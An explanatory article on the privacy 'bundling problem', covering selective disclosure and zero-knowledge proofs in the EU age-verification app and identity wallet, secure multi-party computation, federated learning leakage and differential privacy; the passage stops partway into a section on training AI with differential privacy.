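# The bundling problem: why sharing needed information exposes unwanted information

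## What the bundling problem is and how to find it in a given case

The bundling problem is that someone who needs to share one fact usually has to share others attached to it. A customer who shows a bar her driving licence to prove she is over 18 also reveals her name, address and full date of birth. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Their examples include driving licences, surveillance video and medical scans.

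Needed and unwanted information can be bundled for two reasons. The first is that the usual encoding doesn't allow one item to be separated from the rest. A licence is a single piece of plastic, so showing it to prove one detail reveals everything else printed on it. The second is that an item could be separated, but nobody could trust it without its context. An investigator may want to know only whether a suspect was in a certain place, but the frame of surveillance footage that shows this means little without the street and the people around the suspect, so the passers-by end up in the evidence too.

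Both causes are at work in the licence, so the customer can't solve the problem by cutting out the date of birth and showing only that. The doorkeeper needs to know that a licensing authority recorded the date and that it belongs to the person at the door, and the cut-out piece establishes neither. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* that the doorkeeper compares the photograph with the customer's face, and without that comparison the date could be anyone's. A card that said only "Yes" wouldn't work either, as the bartender example in OpenMined's online course lesson *Limitations of Information Flows* shows.

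### The problems around it

Once someone hands information over, the recipient controls its use, and only law or social pressure restrains misuse. Trask and colleagues call this the copy problem. It makes bundling much more serious, because recipients can keep and use information they did not need. The customer's address, for example, becomes a risk once the bar gets it from the card.

Another difficulty, the edit problem, helps explain why recipients ask for so much context. Whoever holds a piece of information can alter it before sending it, and the recipient cannot tell. In an example from Bluemke and colleagues, the buyer of an AI model that passed an audit has no way of knowing whether the seller changed it afterwards.

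The usual solution is a trusted third party, but this creates the recursive oversight problem. An overseer who guards sensitive information has to see it, so they could misuse it too and need an overseer of their own.

The 2020 paper names the copy, bundling and recursive oversight problems. Its 2024 revision adds the edit problem and treats the copy problem as the root, which the other three make worse. Both versions say the copy problem can't be solved, and the 2020 paper adds that it arguably shouldn't be. OpenMined gives the example of the anti-piracy software that record and film companies use. Computers work by making copies, so preventing copies requires invasive control over other people's machines.

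What remains possible is to narrow what recipients get. Structured transparency is the name Trask and colleagues use for arrangements that enforce who learns what, when, and what they may do with it. They divide it into five capabilities and illustrate each with a posted letter:

- Input privacy lets someone process information without seeing it, as an envelope lets the postal service carry a letter unread.
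- Output privacy keeps the recipient of a result from working back to the data behind it; the letter-writer gets it by leaving sensitive matters out.
- Input verification shows that information came from a trusted source, which is the job of the signature.
- Output verification shows that the agreed processing, and nothing else, produced the result; a letter's nearest equivalent is an unbroken wax seal.
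- Flow governance settles who has the authority to change the arrangement, as if the letter travelled in a safe and only the recipient knew the combination.

With paper and plastic documents, privacy conflicts with verification. If the customer covers the rest of the licence, that information stays private, but the doorkeeper can no longer check that the licence is genuine. Much of the work on unbundling tries to provide both privacy and verification.

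### Finding the bundle

To find what is bundled in a particular case, an analyst can first write the needed fact as *f(x)*, where *x* is the whole record and *f* is the question asked about it. At the bar, *x* is everything on the licence, and *f(x)* is "yes" if the date of birth is at least 18 years ago and "no" otherwise. The analyst then lists everything the transfer exposes, including anything the recipient keeps afterwards, and identifies whether each item beyond *f(x)* was exposed because of encoding, verification, computation, or the asker's own choice.

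Computation is an easily overlooked cause of bundling. The recipient often wants only an answer but receives the raw data because the answer has to be calculated from it. For example, an electricity supplier needs statistics about consumption. If it calculates them from detailed meter readings, it also gets data from which it could infer when people are at home and, as Trask and colleagues note, even which television channel they are watching. Similarly, the owner of a front-door camera cares about perhaps 0.01 per cent of the footage, in OpenMined's illustration, but has to record everything to find it.

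Applied to the licence, the questions give different answers for different items:

| What the bar receives | Why it comes with the answer | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Verification: it ties the card to the person holding it | Another way to show that the card belongs to its holder |
| Name, address, height, eye colour | Encoding: the issuer printed and certified the card as one piece | A document with fields that separate and stay checkable |
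| Day, month and year of birth | Computation: the doorkeeper has to work out the age | A trusted source that works it out beforehand |
| A scan that the bar keeps | The bar's own choice | A rule against it, or a refusal |

The goal is for the recipient to learn *f(x)* and only what *f(x)* implies. Garfinkel, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, gave an everyday example in a talk two years earlier. A police officer who opens a bag to look for a bomb sees everything else in it. With an ideal sniffer dog, the officer would learn only whether the bag contains a bomb. Real dogs make mistakes, and a false alarm leads the officer to open a bag that has no bomb in it.

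The gap between the target and current practice can be measured in bits, where one bit distinguishes between two equally likely possibilities. "Over 18" has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. It carries less when the answer is easy to guess. If 95 of every 100 people at the door are over 18, the answer carries about 0.29 bits on average. A date of birth within the past 80 years is one of about 80 × 365.25 = 29,220 days, so it carries about log₂ 29,220 ≈ 14.8 bits if all are equally likely. The bar therefore receives nearly 15 bits from that field alone, when it needs at most one.

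Those extra bits help to identify people. Singling out one person among 300 million takes about 28 bits, and a date of birth supplies roughly half of them. Latanya Sweeney estimated that zip code, birth date and gender together uniquely identify 87 per cent of the US population, a figure cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026).

The bit count measures how much a disclosure narrows things down, not how much harm it does. A single bit that records a diagnosis can do more damage than a whole birth date. Small answers also add up. Fifteen yes-or-no questions about age, each halving the remaining range, are enough to recover the exact day of birth, because they can distinguish 2¹⁵, or 32,768, days. Anyone who checks a transfer against the target therefore has to look at the whole series of requests, including those from recipients who might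 share their answers with each other.

### Why redaction and trusted third parties fall short

The oldest way to separate bundled information is to black out the unwanted parts. This works when the wanted and unwanted information are in different places, such as separate columns of a table. Trask and colleagues give an MRI scan as an example where they are not, since it is unclear how a hospital could remove the "personal" information without damaging what cancer researchers need.

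A head scan contains the surface of the face, which software can rebuild and match to photographs. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 182 people in which free software ranked the correct person first in up to 59 per cent of cases and commercial systems did so in 92 to 98 per cent. Every scan had a matching photograph in the pool, which made the task far easier than searching the open internet.

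Hospitals and researchers respond by "defacing" scans, which means deleting or altering the facial region. This helps a good deal. In modelling that Pernet and colleagues cite, defaced scans were matched correctly 9.6 per cent of the time with 157 candidates, 0.8 per cent with 6,500 and 0.03 per cent with 865,000. The last rate is still about 260 times better than blind guessing, but much too low for an attacker to rely on any one match.

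But removing the face from a scan leaves the brain, which researchers need and whose shape can also identify a person. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, cite earlier work in which comparisons of brain features re-identified 66 to 73 per cent of subjects after defacing. They then tested a more thorough substitute, in which a hospital releases only an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the scan. With the most revealing of five networks, they linked embeddings from the same patient up to 99 per cent of the time in a set of 69 people and more than 90 per cent in a set of 150. The pools were small, and an attacker needs another scan of the same person, but the same numbers still contained both the useful information and the identifying information.

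Redaction also loses some useful information. Defacing alters facial regions that contain valuable anatomical information, according to *Pitfalls of defacing whole-head MRI* (2025). Still, the experts whom Pernet and colleagues surveyed judged that researchers could share between 38 and 67 per cent of 34 brain data types with minimal restrictions, given safeguards.

Language models have made it easier to identify people from text after names and account handles are removed. Such text once looked safer because those identifiers are easy to remove and piecing together the remaining hints took an investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and gave the remaining text to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 of them, or 67 per cent, and about nine in ten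 of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers acknowledge that people who link their real names are easier to find than most, so the 67 per cent is not an estimate for pseudonymous accounts in general. The agent identified people from ordinary details about jobs, places and interests, and removing all of those would leave little text.

A trusted third party avoids this damage by reading the whole record and passing on only the answer, but the third party still learns everything in the record. OpenMined gives the example of a student who uses medical records for research. If the records are on the student's computer, the supervisor cannot tell whether the student misuses them. Keeping them on the supervisor's computer lets the supervisor watch the student, but then somebody has to watch the supervisor. Laws and professional duties make such arrangements tolerable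 in practice, and most people rely on them whenever they see a doctor or file a tax return. These safeguards make misuse less likely, but they don't reduce what the intermediary knows. Secure computation is meant to remove the need for such an intermediary by letting parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

### Bundles that someone wants, and bundles of uses

In all these cases, both sides would happily drop the extra information. OpenMined describes another kind, the artificial bundling problem, in which the items could be separated but a party with power prefers to keep them together. For example, a news site asks for an email address before it shows an article. A free trial requires full personal details and a credit card. A messaging service lets people write to their friends only if they let it scan their images and links.

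This is why a list of what a transfer exposes should note whether the asker chose to collect each item. A better proof of age doesn't help a reader who must give an email address to read an article, because the publisher wants the address itself. The remedies in such cases are rules, competition and bargaining. Technology supports them by removing the excuse that a service cannot work without the data. Trask and colleagues argue that once a phone can do the processing itself, legislators can require that personal data stay on it.

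OpenMined has since extended the idea from facts to uses. In OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025), "use bundling" means that a data owner must support either every prediction an AI model might ever make or none of them. OpenMined's *Federating AI with Attribution-Based Control* gives the example of a writer who might gladly let a model use her stories to help students with creative writing but refuse to let it generate competing stories. She can't allow one use without the other because, in the notation above, handing over *x* allows every function *f*.

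Besides copying, the other cause is that training adds together the contributions of many sources, and a sum does not show its parts. For example, 7 could be 1 + 6 or 2 + 5. OpenMined proposes keeping general skills such as grammar and reasoning in a shared model and leaving knowledge specific to one source with its owner, whose permission the system would need each time it used that knowledge. Some evidence supports this approach. RETRO, a model that looks things up in an external database, matched GPT-3 with about 25 times fewer parameters.

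The full scheme depends on three assumptions that OpenMined itself lists as untested: that networks can separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge, that the source-specific part can be divided further by owner, and that the pieces can be recombined efficiently. Its main claim, that such control could make a million times more data available to AI, also depends on a prediction about what owners would do once they had the choice. Licensing deals and synthetic data are alternative ways to address the same data shortage, but neither gives the writer any control over individual predictions.

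### A precise answer to a bad question

The procedure takes *f* as given. It can show that a recipient learns only the answer, but not whether the recipient should have it. Trask and colleagues separate these as questions of means and ends, focus mostly on means, and call their tools "morally agnostic". In their example, a company trains an algorithm on people's online activity under perfect encryption, adds noise so that the result doesn't reveal any individual's data, and then uses what it has learned to manipulate those people.

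*You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) discusses a 2018 deal in which Google obtained Mastercard customer data to find out how its advertisements affected spending in shops. Google said that encryption kept each company from viewing the other's personally identifiable records. Yew and colleagues do not dispute that the cryptography works, but they object to the kind of matching it made possible, which lets an advertising platform learn whether an advert on a screen led to a purchase in a shop, when, and for how much.

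## Proving one fact without showing the whole document

In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had breached a contractor that handled its customer support. The breach exposed photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users, who had sent them to appeal against decisions about their age. Discord only needed to know whether each user was old enough. The contractor held pictures of whole documents because a birth date cut out of a document proves nothing, as with the driving licence at the bar.

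The issuer of a digital document can avoid this problem by signing it so that the holder can hide most fields and a recipient can still check the signature.

### Selective disclosure, step by step

Selective disclosure relies on two standard tools. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short, fixed-length string. The same data always gives the same string, and the only practical way to recover the data from the string is to guess the data and hash each guess. A digital signature is a number that only the owner of a private key can produce for a given document and anyone can check with the matching public key.

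1. The issuer, such as a licensing authority, writes each field separately (name, address, birth date, "over 18: yes") and attaches a fresh random value to each one.
2. It hashes each field together with its random value, then signs the whole list of hashes. The signed record also contains an expiry date and a public key that belongs to the holder's phone.
3. When a checker asks for one field, the phone sends that field, its random value, the list of hashes and the signature.
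4. The checker recomputes the hash, looks for it in the list, and tests the signature with the issuer's public key.
5. The phone signs a random number that the checker has just chosen. This shows that the phone holds the private key for the record, so a stolen copy of the record is useless without it.

The last step serves the same purpose as the photograph on a plastic licence, but it ties the record to a phone rather than a face. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, says in *Digital identity wallets* (2025) that making sure the right person is holding the phone depends largely on how well the phone controls access.

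The random values stop the checker from guessing the hidden fields. The checker sees the hash of every field, including the birth date that the customer withheld. Without a random value, the checker could use a computer to hash all 29,220 dates in the past 80 years in less than a second and see which result was on the list. A 128-bit random value multiplies the number of guesses by about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Each field needs its own random value, because a shared one would become known as soon as the customer revealed any field.

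A hash made this way is a commitment. It fixes the data without revealing it, and anyone who knows the data and the random value can later open it by showing both. The holder can't open it to a different birth date, because that would require finding a second input with the same hash.

### What the checker still learns

Selective disclosure can hide a field but can't change one. If a record contains a birth date and no "over 18" field, the customer has to reveal the full date.

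The issuer can prevent this by adding ready-made yes-or-no answers. Germany does so in its version of the EU identity wallet, a phone app for official documents. The interior ministry (BMI)'s *German PID Rulebook (PID-DE)* lists fields for whether the holder has reached 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 21 and 65. The provider works out the answers on the day it issues the record, so a "no" doesn't prove that the holder is still too young. Someone who has just turned 18 needs to request new records.

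The evidence that accompanies the answer also leaks information. A phone that reuses a record shows the same hashes, public key and signature on every visit. EU Age Verification's *Age Verification Profile*, the specification for the EU's age-check app, includes a sample record with a single field, "age_over_18", set to "true". That answer carries at most one bit, but the signature is 512 bits long and unique to the record. A site that stores the signature can recognise the visitor next time. Two sites can compare signatures to find the visitors they share, and an issuer that kept a copy can supply the visitor's name.

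### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the phone prove that it holds a valid record without sending the record or its signature. The cryptographer Claus Schnorr devised a method in the late 1980s that illustrates this in a simple case. The phone stores a secret number *x*. Everyone knows a number *g* and the value *y* = *g*ˣ, calculated in a form of arithmetic where nobody can feasibly find *x* from *y*.

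1. The phone picks a random number *k* and sends *t* = *g*ᵏ, which commits it to *k*.
2. The checker sends a random challenge, *c*.
3. The phone answers with *s* = *k* + *cx*.
4. The checker tests whether *g*ˢ = *t* × *y*ᶜ.

A cheat could prepare an answer to one particular challenge, but anyone who could answer two challenges, *c*₁ and *c*₂, after sending the same *t* could calculate the secret, *x* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/(*c*₁ − *c*₂). The checker learns nothing about *x*, because the random *k* masks it. The checker could have invented the whole exchange alone by choosing *c* and *s* first and then computing *t* = *g*ˢ/*y*ᶜ.

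The statement to prove can be anything a computer can check, including a claim about an AI model. To prove the user's age, the phone proves that it holds a record signed by a specific issuer, that the record has not expired and contains a birth date at least 18 years before today, and that the phone has the matching private key. The phone breaks this check into a very large number of small arithmetic steps and commits to the results. It then answers challenges that test random combinations of the steps, and a false step will almost certainly make an answer fail. To avoid a long exchange of messages, the phone derives the challenges itself by hashing its commitments with a random number from the site, which prevents it from picking challenges that would miss a false step.

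This closes both leaks. The phone compares the birth date with today's date inside the proof, so the birth date stays private even if the record has no "over 18" field. The signature, hashes and public key also stay private, and fresh randomness makes each proof look unrelated to the others. Even an issuer that cooperates with the site can't match a proof to a record.

The site still learns which issuer signed the record, and this usually reveals the country. The EDPS describes a technique called issuer-hiding, which lets the phone prove only that the issuer belongs to a trusted set. The proof does not hide the visitor's internet address or login, either of which can be used to link visits.

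Single-use credentials solve part of the linking problem without a zero-knowledge proof. The issuer supplies a batch of credentials, each with new random values, a new key and a new signature, and the phone uses each one once. Germany does this with credentials that last two months. Sites can't link visits through these credentials, but the issuer has seen every signature and could still identify a visitor if a site shared its data. The EDPS says that large batches also consume resources and make it harder to run the system and cancel credentials.

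| Method | What the site learns about age | Can sites link visits from the record? | Can issuer and site together identify the visitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused record with only a birth date | Full birth date | Yes | Yes |
| Reused record with an "over 18" field | Over 18 | Yes | Yes |
| Single-use records with an "over 18" field | Over 18 | No | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Over 18 | No | No |

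### Europe's app and wallet in late 2026

The EU is introducing an age-verification app that stores only a proof that its user is over 18. It is also introducing a much broader identity wallet, which EU law requires every member state to offer by the end of 2026.

Zero-knowledge proofs are optional in the app. The specification states that apps "should" be able to make them and sites "should" be able to check them, and in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation. If an app makes one, the proof must show that the issuer's signature is valid, the requested answer is "true", the app holds the matching private key, and the record is in date. The record contains no birth date, so the proof serves only to prevent linking.

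Most users don't have this protection yet. In August 2026, the proofs worked only in a closed demonstration version, according to *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren’t Age Verification Silver Bullets* (Barnett, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group.

The specification recommends a method from Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat, researchers at Google. Stapelberg (2025), in *Opening up 'Zero-Knowledge Proof' technology to promote privacy in age assurance*, announced that Google had made its proof libraries open source in July 2025, building on a partnership with the German savings bank group Sparkasse. Some earlier methods need special signatures, such as BBS, that the secure chips in today's phones can't produce. Frigo and shelat's method avoids this problem by proving statements about the ordinary signatures that phones and issuers already use, although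 proofs of this general kind can require a lot of computation.

The wallet's core data set no longer contains an "over 18" field. In 2024 the eIDAS Expert Group's *PID Rulebook*, a working document for the wallet's designers, made the field mandatory. The group explained that if a site only needs to know that someone is an adult, releasing their birth year is "an unnecessary infringement of the User's privacy". But the field is missing from both the mandatory and optional lists in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2026), a February draft. It is also missing from the lists in the regulation the Commission adopted in July, as the German rulebook reproduces them. The mandatory fields are family name, given name, birth date, birth place, nationality and portrait.

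Member states can add their own age fields, as Germany has, or issue a separate proof of age. In a state that did neither, a customer proving their age with the core record would have to reveal their full birth date.

### Asking for too much, and linking visits

The EDPS considers selective disclosure necessary but insufficient, partly because wallets make it easy to hand over data. EU law requires businesses to register what information they may request, but each member state decides whether a business must show the wallet what it is allowed to ask for when making a request. Without such a check, the EDPS warns, automated requests could collect far more personal data than businesses collect today. In places without comprehensive privacy legislation, the EFF noted in an earlier article, checkers face few restrictions on what they can ask.

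A digital wallet shows the user what data a business wants and lets them refuse, which a plastic card can't do. This helps when a business asks for extra data out of carelessness, but much less with artificial bundling, where the business makes the extra data a condition of service.

The portrait raises the same issue. In its April comments on the Commission's draft, the EDPS (2026) objected that software could extract biometric data from the portrait and that the Commission had given no reason for making it mandatory. It recommended considering the portrait as an optional field, and deleting it from the mandatory list unless the Commission specified its uses and safeguards. The adopted text, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), keeps the portrait mandatory but calls for wallets to warn users before they share biometric data and to log every transaction involving the portrait.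 Those measures reduce accidental sharing, but a service can still require the portrait.

The law supports the EDPS on linking. The EU regulation behind the wallet forbids a design that lets issuers or anyone else track users' transactions without the users' authorisation. It also requires support for techniques that prevent linking wherever a service doesn't need to identify the user. Yet the technical standards the Commission chose allow linking through hashes and signatures. The EDPS therefore wanted full protection from the start, even if that delayed the wallet, or at least a design that made it easy to add zero-knowledge proofs later.

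The Commission had reportedly held back because of the limits of current phones, the immaturity of the technology and the lack of standards. Google's library weakens the concern about phones. Single-use records make waiting less harmful, but users must still trust issuers not to compare records with sites. Standards have made some progress, as the February draft refers to one that mentions BBS signatures as an option, which the EDPS welcomed.

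Linking can also happen when a site checks whether the issuer has cancelled a record. If the site checks online at every visit, whoever runs the register could learn which sites a person uses. The EDPS favours records that expire quickly or work only once, because they reduce the need for such checks. The age app's specification currently omits cancellation, and its sample record lasts 90 days.

### The EFF's objections

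The EFF opposes all mandatory online age checks and argues that zero-knowledge proofs don't make them acceptable. One of its objections is that the issuer could track every use of a credential. Iain Corby, executive director of the Age Verification Providers Association, replied that such tracking results from bad design, not from the proofs themselves. He is right about the cryptography, since the phone can make a proof without contacting the issuer. But the objection still applies to an app that ships with its proofs switched off, because sites then receive a signature that the issuer has already seen.

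The EFF also reports that a security researcher bypassed the EU app with a quickly built Chrome extension that got the app to accept the same "over-18" token repeatedly. To address poor implementation, Corby proposes regular certification and audits against international standards. Audits can find faulty software, but there is also a conflict between privacy and detecting misuse. If sites can't link two proofs, they can't easily notice that one adult's phone is supplying proofs to a hundred teenagers. Tying each record to a phone's secure chip would make copying harder, but the app's specification doesn't yet cover this, and an adult could still lend someone the phone.

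Cryptography does least to address the EFF's concern about control. A government could pressure an issuer to withdraw a person's credential, which would shut that person out of every site that demands one. *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*, research by Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi for the browser company Brave, also warns that credentials from centralised authorities can exclude people and create new points of control. Corby replies that zero-knowledge proofs don't require a single issuer. Having several issuers would reduce the danger, but sites or regulators would still have to decide which to trust, and some people would have no credential from any of them. Those people might have to send a photo of an identity document instead, as Discord's users did.

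## Computing a joint answer without pooling the data

A phone can prove its owner's age because it holds the whole record behind the answer, but often the data needed for an answer is split among several parties. Suppose three hospitals have treated 120, 75 and 205 cases of a disease and want to know only the total, 400. Secure computation lets them compute the total without showing their counts to each other or to a trusted third party.

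### Splitting the counts into shares

The simplest method is secret sharing. The hospitals agree to work modulo 1,000, which means they keep only the last three digits of any sum. Hospital A picks two random numbers, 417 and 862, and works out the third number that brings the sum to 120. That number is 841, because 417 + 862 + 841 = 2,120. A keeps one of the three numbers, called shares, and sends one to each of the other hospitals. B and C do the same with their counts.

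| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Sum modulo 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's count | 417 | 862 | 841 | 120 |
| B's count | 233 | 590 | 252 | 75 |
| C's count | 908 | 316 | 981 | 205 |
| Column sum modulo 1,000 | 558 | 768 | 74 | 400 |

Each hospital adds up the shares it holds and announces the result. The announced numbers, 558, 768 and 74, add up to 1,400, which is 400 modulo 1,000. B learns nothing about A's count from the share A sent it, 862, because A was equally likely to send that number whatever its count was.

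A still learns that B and C have 280 cases between them by subtracting its own count from the total. If A and B collude, they can work out that C has 400 − 120 − 75 = 205 cases. With ten hospitals, nine would have to collude to learn the tenth's count.

The method also doesn't verify the counts that hospitals enter. If C entered 0 instead of 205, A and B would get a total of 195, while C could add its 205 and be the only one to know the true total. The hospitals can prevent this by requiring signed inputs and checking the signatures inside the computation, but this slows the computation.

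Governments have used secret sharing where the law kept them from pooling records. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) describes a case from Estonia, where nearly 43 per cent of IT students who had enrolled in the previous five years had failed to graduate by 2012. The industry's association wanted to know whether employers were luring them away. This required both education and tax records, which privacy law kept apart. Two public bodies and the company Cybernetica each ran a server, and the three servers analysed the records jointly. The analysis showed no correlation between working during a degree and failing to finish on time. The records stayed private only if the three operators did not pool what they held.

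### Secret sharing or homomorphic encryption

Adding is easy because each hospital can do its part alone. Multiplying, which most statistics require, is harder. If the hospitals hold two numbers *x* and *y* as shares, the product *xy* includes terms like *x*₁*y*₂, whose factors are held by different hospitals. The usual solution is to prepare shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product, *c* = *ab*. The hospitals then reveal *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*, which look random, and each computes its share of the product from the identity *xy* = *de* + *db* + *ea* + *c*.

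Every such multiplication takes a round of messages. Comparing two numbers takes several rounds, and more for longer numbers, according to *Sharing The Secret* (2026).

Homomorphic encryption avoids this traffic. The hospitals encrypt their counts and upload them to a server, which calculates with the encrypted numbers to produce an encrypted answer. The Paillier scheme, for example, puts each number in an exponent, so multiplying the encrypted counts adds the counts: *g*¹²⁰ × *g*⁷⁵ × *g*²⁰⁵ = *g*⁴⁰⁰. It also mixes in random factors, which stop the server from guessing a count and testing the guess. The key that decrypts the answer would also decrypt each hospital's count, so the hospitals have to keep it away from the server or split it among themselves.

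Paillier can only add encrypted numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption can also multiply them, which is enough for any calculation, but it is very slow. According to *Secure, Verifiable, and Scalable Multi-Client Data Sharing via Consensus-Based Privacy-Preserving Data Distribution* (2026), homomorphic encryption is often 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower than ordinary computing. In 2018, Evans and colleagues judged that fully homomorphic encryption was thousands of times slower than secret sharing and similar methods in typical uses.

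Secret sharing requires more messages, so it suits machines with a fast connection, such as servers in one data centre. Homomorphic encryption requires fewer messages but more computation, which suits hospitals that want to upload their data once and leave the work to a cloud provider. Either method can compute a single total with little communication or computation.

### What the total reveals

Neither method can hide what the answer itself implies. If only A and B take part and the total is 195, A can subtract its own 120 to learn that B has 75 cases, and B can work out A's count the same way. Encryption protects the calculation, but A and B would learn each other's counts even if a perfectly honest person had added the numbers and immediately forgotten them.

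The hospitals can avoid this by bringing in more participants, by releasing less (for example, only whether the total exceeds 150), or by making the answer slightly inaccurate.

### Federated learning

Hospitals often want to train an AI model on their records, which takes far more calculation than a total. Cryptographic methods are expensive at that scale, so many projects use federated learning, in which the records stay where they are and the model travels. Schwermer, Mayer and Jacobsen (2024), in *Federated Computing*, a survey of such systems, describe a round of training roughly as follows:

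1. A server chooses which hospitals will take part.
2. It sends each of them the current model.
3. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and sends back an update, which is a list of changes to the model's internal numbers.
4. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more data. If each case is one training record, A's update counts for 30 per cent, B's for 18.75 per cent and C's for 51.25 per cent.
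5. The server sends the improved model to everyone, and the next round begins.

The weights alone reveal to the server the three counts that the hospitals wanted to hide. The updates can reveal much more, because each hospital calculates its update from its records and the calculation can sometimes be reversed. For example, a tiny model might multiply a patient's age by a coefficient and add a constant. In training, the change to the constant is proportional to the model's error, and the change to the coefficient is proportional to the error times the age. If those changes are 0.5 and 31, anyone who sees the update can divide 31 by 0.5 and learn that the patient is 62.

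An update based on many patients mixes their values together, which makes them harder to recover, but an attacker can sometimes separate them. Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*, simulated six hospitals training a small language model on public medical texts with the names removed. A malicious server added a small component to the model that kept different pieces of text apart in the updates. From single updates, the server rebuilt 31 to 44 per cent of sentences word for word. Larger batches helped only a little. In one comparison, increasing the batch from 64 text fragments per update to 256 lowered the rate from 42 to 37 per cent.

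These figures describe a worst case, as the researchers acknowledge. The hospitals had no defences, and they could have noticed the extra component, which made the model about 1.4 per cent larger. A server that follows the rules is much less dangerous, at least with images. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, found that rebuilding images from updates "appears improbable" in modern systems with such a server. They did not test text or malicious servers. Several of them work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software.

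Uncertainty about the risk has already affected projects. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the updates might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project was not extended.

### Secure aggregation

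Secure aggregation hides the individual updates from the server and lets it see only their sum. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. The three case counts show how this works. Suppose A and B agree on 310, A and C on 520, and B and C on 128:

- A sends 120 + 310 + 520 = 950.
- B sends 75 − 310 + 128 = −107, which is 893 modulo 1,000.
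- C sends 205 − 520 − 128 = −443, which is 557 modulo 1,000.

The server adds 950, 893 and 557 to get 2,400, which is 400 modulo 1,000. The random numbers have cancelled out. Real updates contain millions of numbers, and the hospitals mask each one this way. They can also multiply their updates by their case counts before masking them, so the server never needs the separate counts.

If C loses its connection before sending anything, its random numbers don't cancel and the server gets 843 instead of 195. A widely used protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues can recover from such dropouts, but the work needed to set it up grows with the square of the number of participants, according to *Combinatorial Privacy* (2026). That hardly matters for three hospitals, which form three pairs, but a thousand phones form 499,500 pairs.

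Secure aggregation would have stopped the server in the radiology experiment from examining each hospital's update separately. It doesn't protect the hospitals from each other, because every participant receives the average and can subtract its own part. In the Swedish pilot, each of the two providers could have recovered the other's exact update this way.

With more participants, the others' updates stay mixed together, but that may not be enough to protect their data. In November 2026, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues showed in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* that an ordinary participant can recover text from the average. In one test, four other participants had each trained on 32 short extracts from film reviews, and the attacker recovered 100 of the 128 exactly. It found 51 on the first pass, subtracted their effect from the average, and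 then found another 49.

The attack works best on one family of model designs, and it recovered almost nothing once the average covered enough text. With longer texts, up to a third of the sentences it returned were wrong. In the film-review test, adding random noise to the updates reduced exact recovery to zero at every noise level the researchers tried.

### Differential privacy

Noise can also protect the hospitals' total. Suppose they publish a total of 400, and then publish 399 after removing one patient's record. Anyone who knows whose record they removed can compare the totals and learn that this patient had the disease, which neither total reveals alone.

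Differential privacy prevents this by adding enough noise to make the two situations hard to tell apart. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of records that differ by one person, and let *M* be the procedure that produces the published answer. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*].

Here exp(ε) is about 2.718 raised to the power ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, no answer is more than 2.72 times as likely with a given person's record as without it. An observer who started with even odds that the record was included can become at most 73 per cent sure either way.

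The Laplace mechanism achieves this for a count. It adds random noise *z* with probability density proportional to exp(−|*z*|/*b*), so noise further from zero is less likely. The scale *b* is the most that one person can change the answer, divided by ε. One patient changes a count by at most 1, so *b* = 1 when ε = 1. Suppose the hospitals publish 402. The noise was 2 if the true total is 400, and 3 if it is 399. Noise of 2 is about 2.72 times as likely as noise of 3, which is the limit for ε = 1.

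The standard deviation of this noise is √2 × *b*, or about 1.4. That is 0.35 per cent of a total of 400, which hardly matters. For a ward with 4 cases it is 35 per cent, and the published figure could easily be 2 or 6. Differential privacy therefore works much better for large groups than for small ones.

Answering repeated questions weakens the protection. If the hospitals answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the answers and reduce the error to about 0.14. The hospitals therefore need to set a total privacy budget and divide it among the questions. If ten questions share a budget of ε = 1 equally, each gets 0.1, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of about 14.

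The hospitals also have to decide whether the noise should protect individual patients or whole hospitals. If A and B publish their total of 195 with noise that has a standard deviation of 1.4, A can still subtract its own 120 cases and learn that B has about 75. The noise hides whether any one patient is in the data, but it barely hides B's count. Protecting a whole hospital with up to 205 cases to the same degree would require a standard deviation of about 290, which would make a total of 400 useless.

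Facts about a whole group also stay visible, by design. If the noisy figures show that most workers at a certain factory have the disease, an insurer could infer that a particular worker probably has it, even if that worker's record was never in the data. Differential privacy limits only what people can learn from one person's participation, so it doesn't prevent them from inferring things about that person from other people's records.

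### The cost in AI training

Developers can train AI models with differential privacy by limiting how much each training example can change the model and adding noise to every update. A count of patients already has such a limit, because one patient changes it by at most 1.

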